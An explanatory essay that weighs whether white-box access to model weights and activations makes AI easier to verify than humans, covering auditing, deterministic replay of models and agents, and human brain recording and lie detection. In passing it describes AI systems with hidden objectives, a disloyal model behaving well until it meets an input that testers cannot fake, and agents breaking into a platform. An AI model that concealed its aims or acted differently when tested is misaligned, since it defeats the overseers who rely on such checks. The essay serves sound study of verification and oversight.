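# Whether white-box access makes AI more verifiable than any human

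## The claim and what it rests on

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind a chatbot, is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers. The company that trained the model can look up any of these numbers, change it and run the program again. Nobody can do anything comparable to a living human brain. Because of this difference, several writers on AI safety argue that people can, or one day will be able to, look inside an AI system and determine whether it is honest or loyal with more confidence than they could for another person. The usual shorthand is that AI systems are "white boxes" and brains are "black boxes".

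If white-box access makes AI more verifiable than any human, a government could check an AI adviser before relying on it, and two hostile parties could agree to trust the same machine. If it doesn't, people may hand over power based on an inspection that didn't establish what they thought it did.

### A network small enough to write out

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, and the connections between them. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a fixed factor, adds up the results and adds a fixed offset. Many networks then replace a negative total with zero. The factors and offsets are the network's *weights*. Training determines them, and they stay the same whatever the user types in. The totals that the neurons compute are *activations*, which vary with the input.

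Consider a network with two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1. Both feed two middle neurons, which feed a single output. The first middle neuron computes A + B. The second computes A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The output is the first neuron's activation minus twice the second's. Eight weights describe the whole network: four 1s on the connections from the inputs, offsets of 0 and −1 on the middle neurons, and 1 and −2 on the connections to the output. Since there are only four possible input combinations, every value that occurs in the network fits in a small table.

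| A | B | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Output if the −2 becomes −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. After an edit to a single weight, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, as the last column shows. Someone who can see the eight numbers will spot the edit immediately, but someone who can only choose inputs and read outputs will miss it unless they try setting both inputs to 1, because the two versions agree on the other three input pairs.

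Anyone with the weights can also calculate how sensitive the output is to each one. When both inputs are 1, raising the −2 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, and raising the other weight next to the output by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2. The full list of these sensitivities is a *gradient*. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, repeatedly computes the gradient of a measured error and changes all the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the error.

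White-box access is the ability to read and change a model's weights and activations and to compute gradients. Black-box access is only the ability to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access works the same way with billions of weights as with eight, since the computer has to hold every weight and calculate every activation to run the model at all. A reader could look at eight numbers and see that they amounted to "exactly one", but that step does not carry over so easily to a network with billions of weights.

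### White to whom

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" come from software testing and computer security. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, applied them to external audits of AI models. They define white-box access as full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. Grey-box access covers the many levels between white and black, in which an auditor sees some internal information, such as a few activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. They call one very light shade of grey "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor may run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. "Outside-the-box access" is a separate category that covers resources beyond the model itself, such as its training data, its documentation and the developer's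 own test results.

Other papers draw the lines differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a study of how to investigate AI systems after an incident, includes in white-box access the training data and the whole process that produced the model, which Casper and colleagues would count as outside the box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts fine-tuning as grey-box access. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that an inspector had "white-box access" unless the inspector lists what it covered.

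In all these definitions, the colour describes a relation between a person and a system, which the slogan "AIs are white boxes" obscures. The same model is a white box to the company that owns it and a black box to its customers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses the model's owner as its standard example of a white-box investigator, and a regulator who arrives after the event as its standard example of a black-box one. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), black-box access is typical of most current third-party evaluations.

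### Who has made the argument

The version of the claim that concerns trust most directly appears in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years. Such an institution would depend on its AI workers staying loyal, so its managers would need a way to check their loyalty. Managers could simulate situations the AI might meet and watch what it does, but a disloyal system could behave well until it met an input that testers cannot fake. Their example is the factors of a very large number, which anyone can confirm by multiplying them, but which testers cannot put into a test if they cannot find them.

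Access to the internals is supposed to fill this gap. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that because AI systems are digital, supervisors could see their internal computations and, "insofar as these were at all interpretable", use them to find out why a system behaved well in a test. Supervisors could also treat any sign that the system was trying to work out whether it was being tested as a red flag, or alter its beliefs so that it thought the test was a real situation. With strong enough tools, they could look for its goals directly.

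Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, named "the white box argument" in September 2023 while arguing against a moratorium on AI research. She said that, to her knowledge, nobody had put it in writing before. She started from the idea that developers make a system safe by noticing bad behaviour, choosing a correction and trying again. Parents and pet owners do the same with very poor tools, since they cannot observe or adjust the connections in a brain and must rely on example, reward and punishment. Developers can read and change everything in the network.

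Quintin Pope, writing in the same debate, sorted the ways of influencing another mind into three groups and compared their use on humans and AIs. Prompting works through the other mind's surroundings, for example with arguments, threats or offers of trade. An AI's developer controls all of its surroundings and can try many prompts without the AI knowing about earlier attempts. Training includes schooling and propaganda for humans, but an AI's developer can set the exact objective and test the result in millions of situations. Cognitive interventions act on thought directly. Pope's closest everyday human example was getting someone drunk to make them more agreeable, whereas researchers routinely make far more precise changes inside AI models. This comparison worried Pope, who concluded that if AIs are so much easier to control than people, AI will tend to concentrate power in the hands of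 its owners.

Belrose and Pope then wrote the essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% and drew several replies. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) complained that different fields use "white box" and "black box" differently and asked both sides to stop using the terms.

Shulman returned to the subject in a long 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. He said AI "has the potential to be more transparent than humans", so that people could verify how a system works for themselves and to one another. A voter who asks a company's chatbot how to regulate that company, for example, has good reason to doubt the answer. Shulman proposed that each political side should be able to check the AI's honesty itself or through experts it trusts. Left-wing and right-wing computer scientists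 might each train a model to predict events accurately, use interpretability techniques (methods for explaining in human terms what goes on inside a model) to locate what the model treats as true, and find that their models agree. He also wanted rival factions to audit automated police and armies jointly, to confirm that the machines would refuse to take part in a coup.

### The argument in four steps

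Put together, these writings support an argument of the following form. No one of the authors states it in exactly these words.

1. A developer can read and change every internal variable of an AI system.
2. Nobody can do this to a human brain.
3. People can turn such access into knowledge of what the system aims at and what it will do.
4. Therefore people can verify an AI system better than they can verify any human being.

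Verifying a system here means establishing with evidence that it has a stated property. The most important property for this claim is having no hidden objective, meaning an aim that influences the system's behaviour but that the system does not disclose.

Premises 1 and 2 are close to common ground. Byrnes, who is far more pessimistic about AI than Belrose and Pope, hopes everyone can accept both that a language model's developers can view any or all of its weights and activations and perform gradient descent on it, and that even a mouse has far too many neurons for anyone to measure and manipulate them all in real time. Premise 2, however, depends on living tissue and present instruments, not on being human as such. Forethought illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone copies a person's brain into a computer, and the person's mind becomes open to inspection because it runs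 as software. Testers could hold thousands of conversations with separate copies of the person, some under stress and some relaxed, and monitor the neural activity throughout. Forethought thinks the conversations alone would give an excellent understanding of the person's goals.

Premise 3, which takes the argument from access to knowledge, is much less secure. Byrnes pairs his point about access with one about understanding. In 2023 he thought that if a language model reliably answers "apple" to a certain prompt, a satisfying explanation of why it did not answer "banana" might take decades of work. By contrast, if an airplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably explain the fault quite soon. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, likewise objected that having the weights is a long way from understanding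 them. Premise 3 therefore needs the most rigorous testing of the four, and much of the research on the internals of models in effect tests it.

The premise also assumes that the system contains an aim for an inspector to find. Belrose herself doubts this. In discussion of her essay she called goals "somewhat useful fictions" that help people predict a system's behaviour in some settings. If she is right, an inspector who looks for a goal among the weights may be looking for something that exists only in the observer's description, and would have to verify something else, such as how the system behaves across a range of conditions. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies ideas from personnel security to AI, raises a related difficulty. It draws on a model of human trustworthiness whose dimensions include benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. It judges that the last three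 transfer to AI reasonably well but that benign intentions, the kind of property inspection is supposed to reveal under premise 3, are less clear-cut.

Even if premise 3 is true, the conclusion does not yet follow, because premise 2 rules out only one way of learning about people and does not show that they know little about each other. An employer can look at a candidate's record, talk to former colleagues, and draw on a lifetime's experience of minds built much like the candidate's. The conclusion has to compare everything that inspection reveals about an AI with everything that these ordinary sources reveal about a person. When they wrote, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought that humanity still knew less about how to predict and control advanced AI systems than about how to predict and control humans.

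### Better than for a human, or good enough

The conclusion has two readings that are easy to confuse. The comparative reading is that people can learn more about whether an AI is trustworthy than about whether a human is. The absolute reading is that they can learn enough about an AI to rely on it. Neither implies the other. Suppose, hypothetically, that interviews and background checks catch 20% of disloyal employees, and that inspecting a model's internals catches 60% of disloyal models. Inspection would then be three times as effective but would still miss 40% of disloyal models.

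How much such a miss matters depends on the system's position. A disloyal clerk has limited reach, but a company can run many copies of one model, all with the same weights and so the same flaw. Belrose and Pope mostly asked whether AI is easier to shape than a child or an employee. Belrose pointed out that human upbringing sets a modest standard, since plenty of people turn out selfish when they can get away with it. Shulman's examples need the absolute reading. If machines make up most of a country's armed forces, the survival of its democracy depends on their loyalty, and it would be little comfort that the generals of an earlier age were even harder to read. The same reading is needed for an institution meant to last millions of years.

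Each reading of the claim can also be about either present or future AI. Shulman spoke of what AI "has the potential" to be. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman judged it more likely than not that a high degree of transparency could eventually be achieved, but by an institution that selects its systems partly for being interpretable and devotes large resources to analysing them. They noted that a dominant institution could use very inefficient methods because it would have no competitors. A company racing its rivals to release the next model is in a different position. Pope made a moderate claim about the present. He found it plausible that AIs and humans were already at rough parity in controllability, with better methods for AI likely to arrive much faster than better methods for humans. Evidence that inspection fails on today's models therefore counts against claims about the present, but it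 bears on claims about the future only to the extent that there is reason to think the failure will last.

### Controlling a system and verifying it

Soares (2023), *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, raised the objection about the gap between weights and understanding. Pope, speaking for himself and not for Belrose, replied in the comments that Soares had misread the essay. He wrote that the point about white boxes had "nothing to do with mech interp", or nearly nothing. Mech interp is short for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out step by step how a model's internals produce its behaviour. Pope said he and Belrose meant that an optimiser with access to the weights controls a system better than one without, even if the person using it has no idea how the system works inside.

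The small network shows what he had in mind. Suppose a developer wants the output to be 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Gradient descent will find changes to the weights that reduce the error, so the developer can control the network without learning what either middle neuron computes. Conversely, an inspector might establish that a model has a hidden objective but have no reliable way to remove it. Control means being able to make a system behave as intended, while verification means having good evidence that it does or will. The original white box argument was meant to be about control, and it gives premise 3 no direct support.

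Belrose's argument about training might give the claim some indirect support. Belrose held that gradient descent would almost surely make a secret plan to harm people less likely, since such a plan does nothing to improve the model's score in training. If training reliably weeds out hidden objectives, knowing how a developer trained a model is evidence about the model, much as knowing how a factory makes its bolts is evidence about an untested bolt. That evidence is only as good as the theory of training behind it. A developer who is confident in the training method may feel no need to look further, but the rival parties in Shulman's example did not train the model. They would have to take the developer's word for how the training went unless they could examine the records or the model themselves.

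## Recording, pausing and replaying a model

To examine a model, an inspector first needs an accurate record of what it computed. A language model's run is all arithmetic on stored numbers, so in principle the record can be exact to the last digit. In practice the record is enormous, and repeating a run exactly takes more care than one might expect with a computer program.

### One pass through the model

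A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Software splits the input text into tokens, and the model looks up a vector (an ordered row of numbers) for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

Each layer updates every vector in two stages. In the first, *attention*, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token, all of them smaller vectors. It compares a token's query with its own key and the keys of all the tokens before it, then mixes those tokens' values, giving more weight to the ones whose keys match better. Only attention moves information from one token to another. The second stage is a network like the one with two middle neurons, but with thousands of them, and it processes each token's vector separately. The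 model adds the result of each stage to the vector, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the *residual stream*. In the text "The capital of France is", the vector for "is" starts out the same as for any other "is". By the last layer it has to contain whatever the model needs to predict "Paris".

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score (a *logit*) for every token in the list, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 500-token answer takes about 500 passes. The software caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, so each new pass computes vectors only for the newest token.

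The computer holds each of these results in memory at least briefly, and a developer can copy it. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this while a model serves users. The tool can capture the residual stream before, between and after the two stages of a layer, the queries, keys and values, the numbers inside the second-stage network, and the final scores. It cannot capture the proportions in which attention mixes the values, because graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, usually compute attention in one fused operation that never writes those proportions out. A developer who wants them must change that operation.

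Copying a model's intermediate values can also change its output. A GPU holds some of these values at higher precision than the model's storage format, and copying them out rounds them early. In Yu and colleagues' tests on a small model, capturing values at most points left the output identical to the last bit, but capturing the queries and keys in a 16-bit format changed it slightly.

A developer can also pause the run at these points. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a library that lets researchers read a value in the middle of a pass, or overwrite it before the pass continues to test what that value does. The length of the pause doesn't affect the arithmetic. The state of a paused model is entirely numbers, so a developer can save it, resume it a month later, or start a hundred copies from the same point.

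### How much there is to save

If a model has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, saving one vector per layer and token for a text of 1,000 tokens (about 750 English words) means storing 32 × 4,096 × 1,000 numbers, or about 131 million. At two bytes each, they take up about 262 megabytes. The text itself takes up only 2 kilobytes, at the 2 bytes per token given in *Llama Scope* (2024). A person reading one number per second without a break would need more than four years to read them all.

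An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a web browser and reading what they return. If an agent processes 10 million tokens, the same record grows to 2.6 terabytes, even with only one vector per layer for each token. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites traffic of about 2 trillion tokens a day for OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models. If a model of the size in this example handled all of that traffic, the record would grow by about 524 petabytes a day. It would grow faster for the largest models, which have more layers and longer vectors.

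Researchers do store activations on a smaller scale. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) stored them to train interpretability tools for Google's Gemma 2 models. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one point in one layer of the 9-billion-weight model took about 100 tebibytes at four bytes per number (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes). The total for every capture point in that model and a smaller one was about 17,000 tebibytes. The paper calculated that keeping the data for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating it again. *Llama Scope* instead generated activations as needed, because its disks could not deliver stored ones fast enough. Neither approach comes near the scale of a commercial service, since OpenRouter handles 8 billion tokens in about six minutes.

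The speed at which values can be moved off the GPU also limits recording. With one capture point per layer and two more at the end, Yu and colleagues' tool slowed models by 1.0 to 3.3%. With seven points per layer, the slowdown was still at most 6.8%. But when they switched on all 325 points in a test where the model only read text, the run took roughly seven to eight times as long, because the GPU produced values faster than the connection to the rest of the computer could carry them. When that happens, an operator has to either let the service stall or leave some requests unrecorded, and those gaps are likely to fall at the busiest times.

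### Recomputing instead of storing

A laboratory does not have to keep a model's activations, because it can recompute them from the weights and the tokens. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes a common way to save memory in training by discarding activations during a pass and recomputing them later. Investigators therefore don't have to guess in advance which activations will matter. If an agent deletes a file at its 4,000th step, an investigator can feed the transcript back in, stop just before the command and look at any layer.

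The only deliberate randomness in a run is the choice of each token. The software takes its random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called the *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same series. With the same weights, input and seed, the model should write the same answer again. An investigator who has the full transcript doesn't need the seed, since they can feed the model the recorded tokens one by one, whatever it would have picked this time. Engineers call this *teacher forcing*, and Cankaya used it to compare runs under different conditions. By contrast, a person whom an investigator asks to go through a decision again remembers the first time.

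### Why an exact repeat can fail

A seed controls the choice of tokens but has no effect on the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it gets 1,234, rounds to 1,230, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240. A language model adds up thousands of products to get a single activation, and a GPU splits these sums into parts to work on them simultaneously.

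*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traced most of the variation in a model's answers to the way servers process many users' requests together, in a *batch*. The software divides up the sums in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size, which changes the order of addition. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had assumed that the variation arose because parts of the calculation finish in an unpredictable order, but on one GPU the same large matrix multiplication gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row.

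To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the Qwen3-235B model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and had the software always pick the most probable token, so that no token was chosen at random. The model produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of the 1,000 answers went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in rounding is enough to change which one is picked, and the model then generates the later tokens from a different text. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the problem is especially pronounced in models that write out long chains of reasoning, where it can change the accuracy of the final answers.

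Teacher forcing stops this cascade because the investigator fixes the tokens. The activations still differ, usually slightly, but the difference can extend beyond the last digit. Cankaya compared two versions of NVIDIA's mathematical software on the same type of GPU and found that the activations differed by 1 to 5%.

One remedy is to make the order of addition independent of the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers came out the same, but a server that had taken 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests now took 42. Large services slow down more than that in some setups, and *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop of up to 52% in tokens per second. *CoRun* (2026) argues that repeatable answers don't require complete independence from the batch, and instead schedules and pads requests.

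These remedies do not always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models. One test matters particularly for investigators, who will normally recompute activations by feeding in the finished transcript all at once, because that is faster than processing it one token at a time, as the model did when writing it. The test checked whether both methods give the same scores for the next token, bit for bit, at 384 positions. The table shows how many positions matched for each repeatable mode with two alternative attention programs, FlashAttention 3 and Triton.

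| Software and mode | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, repeatable, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, repeatable, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, default | 59 | 5 |
| SGLang, repeatable, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, repeatable, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

Most repeatable modes worked perfectly on one model and failed on the other. Qin and colleagues note that a mismatch shows numerical variation, not necessarily a fault, and that passing such a test proves nothing about untested cases. Their system, Vosti, therefore comes with a machine-checked proof that scheduling, batching and caching cannot alter a request's scores, although the proof assumes that some components, such as the compiler, are correct. Vosti is faster than vLLM's repeatable modes but slower than either program's default. Its guarantee of identical bits, like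 that of *BlockLock* (2026), another recent system, holds only for a fixed combination of hardware, software and number format.

Cankaya leaves the software unchanged and has an operator record the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among GPUs, and the batch size at each pass. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it adds one whole number per pass to the record. When these conditions were fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit, even on different GPUs of the same type. The exceptions came from certain routines, used for models with heavily compressed weights, that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

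An investigator may not own the same GPUs that ran the model, so Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor. On one attention stage of a small model, at 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate values matched. The program doesn't yet handle the design that most leading models use, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, but Cankaya expects that supporting it will require no new kinds of arithmetic.

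### When an agent's surroundings change

An agent's run also depends on things outside the model. A web page may have changed since the agent read it, and a file the agent deleted is no longer there. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every answer the agent's program receives from the model or a tool, and returns those answers to the program on replay. The investigator can also choose a cut point, keep the recorded answers on one side and run new code live on the other, for instance to check whether a repaired safeguard would have stopped the harmful action. Chawla and Koul showed this on six recorded failures with simulated model calls, so their results concern the code around the model more than the model.

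*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) likewise records the output of every model call, because companies' hosted models do not reliably give the same output for the same input. It also measures how often a replayed agent takes the same action. A model on the researchers' own computer, answering one request at a time with a fixed seed, did reproduce its outputs exactly.

Recorded tool replies are enough only as long as the agent does what it did before. If an investigator changes one instruction to see whether the agent would still have deleted the file, the agent may send a tool a request it never made in the original run, for which there is no recorded reply. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore calls for an explicit rule for such requests, and for resetting the simulated surroundings between attempts. Investigating an incident can thus require a working copy of everything the agent touched.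 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reached a similar view after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run all the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and see complete transcripts or environments.

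### What a complete record settles

If a laboratory has kept a complete record of a run and an investigator has repeated it bit for bit, the investigator knows which computation took place. They can then check whether the company secretly added an instruction to the prompt, swapped in another model or altered an activation partway through.

Cankaya proposes that the laboratory store a *hash* of a single vector near the end of the computation, rather than every activation. A hash is a short code that in practice changes whenever the data behind it changes. An auditor recomputes the vector and compares the codes. Auditors can also check a random sample of records. If an operator misreports one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the false ones. Rounding differences also provide evidence of how the operator ran the model, because a different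 GPU, software version or batch size usually changes the digits slightly. Making answers independent of the batch removes part of this evidence, since an auditor can no longer tell from the numbers whether the operator ran undeclared requests alongside the declared ones.

A matching replay doesn't show that the software implements the model's design correctly. Qin and colleagues point out that a perfectly repeatable system can produce the wrong scores every time.

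A record also needs interpretation. It might show that the 2,017th number in layer 20 was 0.83 when the agent wrote "delete", but the investigator needs separate methods and evidence to determine whether that number had to do with hiding evidence, tidying up a folder or neither.

The record also doesn't cover inputs the model never received. In the network with eight weights, the two versions agree on three of the four input pairs. The second middle neuron is 0 in all three, so even complete recordings of the activations on those pairs would not reveal the edited weight. An inspector who also had the weights could compute the fourth case. A language model with a list of 100,000 tokens has 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. An inspector can run any of these but not all of them, and needs another way to learn about the rest.

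## What can be measured inside a person

Neuroscientists can record single cells in a living human brain and work out some of the words a person is silently saying. Polygraph examiners have looked for lies in bodily signals for about a century. Still, nobody can read and alter a brain as a developer can read and alter a model, so the argument's second premise holds, though the size of the gap depends on how well these methods work.

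### Recording from single neurons

Neurons signal by firing short electrical pulses. To record individual neurons in a person, a surgeon has to place an electrode inside the brain, very close to them. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, and according to The Transmitter's *Probe captures neuronal conversations in people*, the devices traditionally used in people record only a few dozen at a time.

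Neuropixels, a newer probe, is a silicon needle with hundreds or thousands of recording sites along its length. In two patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, it recorded more than 200 neurons over five to ten minutes. *A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow* (Layard Horsfall, Toma and colleagues, 2026) describes six operations in Britain over which the yield rose to 146. Two hundred neurons are about one in 430 million of those in a human brain. The same fraction of the 8 billion weights in Llama-3.1-8B would be about 19.

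Researchers recording from neurons in people also work under very different conditions from those examining a model in a laboratory. Brown, Okorokova and colleagues (2026), in *High-Density Multi-Depth Human Recordings Using 45 mm Long Neuropixels Probes*, used a probe that reaches deep structures such as the hippocampus, which is important for memory. It can record from 384 of its 4,416 sites at once. All nine participants were having brain surgery for medical reasons, and seven were under general anaesthesia. The recordings lasted between 5 and about 22 minutes. Breathing, heartbeat and speech moved the brain against the probe, so neurons drifted past the recording sites. The staff unplugged equipment and put their phones in airplane mode to keep electrical noise out of the signal.

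The pulses correspond loosely to a model's activations. The nearest thing to a model's weights is the strength of the synapses, the connections between neurons. There are around 100 trillion synapses, according to an article by Nick Chater and Simon Myers for Warwick Business School. A Neuropixels probe does not measure their strengths, and no other instrument can measure them all in a living person. Doctors can alter brain activity, for instance by passing a current through an implanted electrode, but the current affects many nearby cells at once, and nobody can reset the brain to an earlier state afterwards.

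Measurements made without surgery are much coarser. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag neural activity by several seconds. It typically divides the brain into cubes two or three millimetres wide, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field, track changes within milliseconds but blur together the activity of large areas.

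### Decoding words from brain activity

An instrument that records few neurons can still provide useful information if the person cooperates. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes work with four people who had little or no intelligible speech because of illness or stroke. Each had several 64-electrode implants in the part of the brain that controls movement, including the movements of speech. The aim was a device that would let them communicate by imagining a sentence instead of trying to say it.

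Three of the participants imagined saying sentences that appeared on a screen, while a decoder turned the signals into text. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. With 125,000 words, it got between 26% and 54% wrong for the two participants who tried it. The researchers trained each decoder on up to an hour of that person's imagined speech, as well as earlier recordings of the same person trying to speak aloud.

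Kunz and colleagues also tested whether a decoder could pick up thoughts that participants had not been asked to put into words. As two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, a decoder limited to numbers produced numbers that tended to rise. When participants thought about open questions, such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish. Kunz and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet decoded complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

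Speech decoders can still pick up inner speech. One trained only on attempted speech decoded imagined sentences at better than chance. The researchers tested two safeguards. One trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked on recorded data. The other kept the device locked until the user thought of a keyword, and in one participant the system detected the keyword's presence or absence with 98.75% accuracy. Both safeguards depend on whoever builds the decoder, and a hostile operator could leave them out. A person's own protection depends partly on how they habitually think. When one participant had to remember a row of arrows, the signal was stronger if she memorised them as words than as a picture.

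Decoding from outside the skull is less accurate. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (2025) used EEG and MEG data from 723 people who were hearing or reading words. With 50 words to choose from, the decoder picked the right one 20% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing and 39.5% in an earlier study that used an electrode implanted in one person's brain. Averaging the responses to several presentations of the same word quickly raised the accuracy, but an interrogator could not record a passing thought several times. Imagined speech is even harder to decode because, as *The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech* (2026) explains, no outward sign marks when it starts.

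The clearest evidence on consent comes from fMRI. Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues, in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), had three people each listen to about 16 hours of stories in a scanner. A decoder trained on one person's scans could then roughly paraphrase a new story from that person's brain activity. A decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance. Participants could also defeat their own decoder by counting, naming animals or telling themselves a different story. In 2025, Tang and Huth reported cutting the scanning needed from a new person to about an hour by matching that person's responses to those of people already scanned at length. Even with less scanning, the person must lie still and pay attention.

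### Lie detection

A decoder that recovered every silently spoken word would still not establish whether a person was loyal, since people can lie to themselves or not think about their plans during a test. Lie detection comes closer to what matters here, whether a person is concealing something, and the baseline for comparison is low. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged, without special equipment, whether others were lying. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

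A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. In the most common type of test, the examiner mixes questions about the incident ("Did you take the money?") with comparison questions that most people would find uncomfortable ("Have you ever lied to someone who trusted you?"). The theory is that a guilty person reacts more strongly to the questions about the incident, and an innocent person to the comparison questions. But no bodily reaction is specific to lying, and an innocent person may well react more strongly to the accusation than to a question about old lies.

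In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council reviewed the evidence on polygraph accuracy. It measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The median was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in a much smaller number of studies of real investigations. The Council's committee judged that polygraphs distinguish lies from truth about a specific incident at rates well above chance but well below perfection, if the people tested have no training in how to beat the test.

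How many people a test will wrongly accuse depends on where the examiner sets the threshold, so it cannot be determined from the index alone. *Sensitivity* is the share of liars a test flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of truthful people it flags. The committee calculated both for an index of 0.90, slightly above the medians, at one threshold meant to catch most liars and another meant to clear most truthful people.

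| Method | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement without instruments (Bond and DePaulo) | 47% | 39% |
| Polygraph, index 0.90, threshold set to catch most liars | 80% | 16% |
| Polygraph, index 0.90, threshold set to spare most truthful people | 20% | 0.4% |
| fMRI after a staged crime (Kozel and colleagues, 2009) | 100% (9 of 9) | 67% (10 of 15) |

The committee warned against using the polygraph to screen government employees for spies. Almost all employees are innocent, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false accusations. The committee also expected the test to be less accurate in screening than in a criminal investigation, because the examiner has no particular incident to ask about.

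Scientists have since disagreed about whether the evidence has improved. William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar, in a 2019 update of the review, found that the quality of the research had changed little and that the committee's conclusions still stood. One of their main criticisms is that studies of real cases often rely on confessions to establish who lied. Examiners usually obtain confessions by questioning people who have failed the test, so a liar who passes seldom confesses and the studies miss the error. Charles Honts, Steven Thurber and Mark Handler were more favourable in a 2021 analysis of 138 data sets. They found that the test adds information beyond unaided judgement for almost any proportion of liars among those tested. The two reviews disagree mainly about how much laboratory studies and confessions can establish, and more studies of the same kind will not settle that.

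Kozel and colleagues also pioneered lie detection with fMRI. In a 2005 study, participants took either a ring or a watch and denied taking both. The researchers correctly identified the stolen object for 28 of 31 people, but they knew in advance that everyone was lying about one of the two. The 2009 study in the table included people who had committed no staged crime, and the method wrongly flagged two-thirds of them. In a 2014 review, Martha Farah and colleagues pointed out that brain areas that become more active during lies may be responding to extra effort or to memory, as they do in other tasks.

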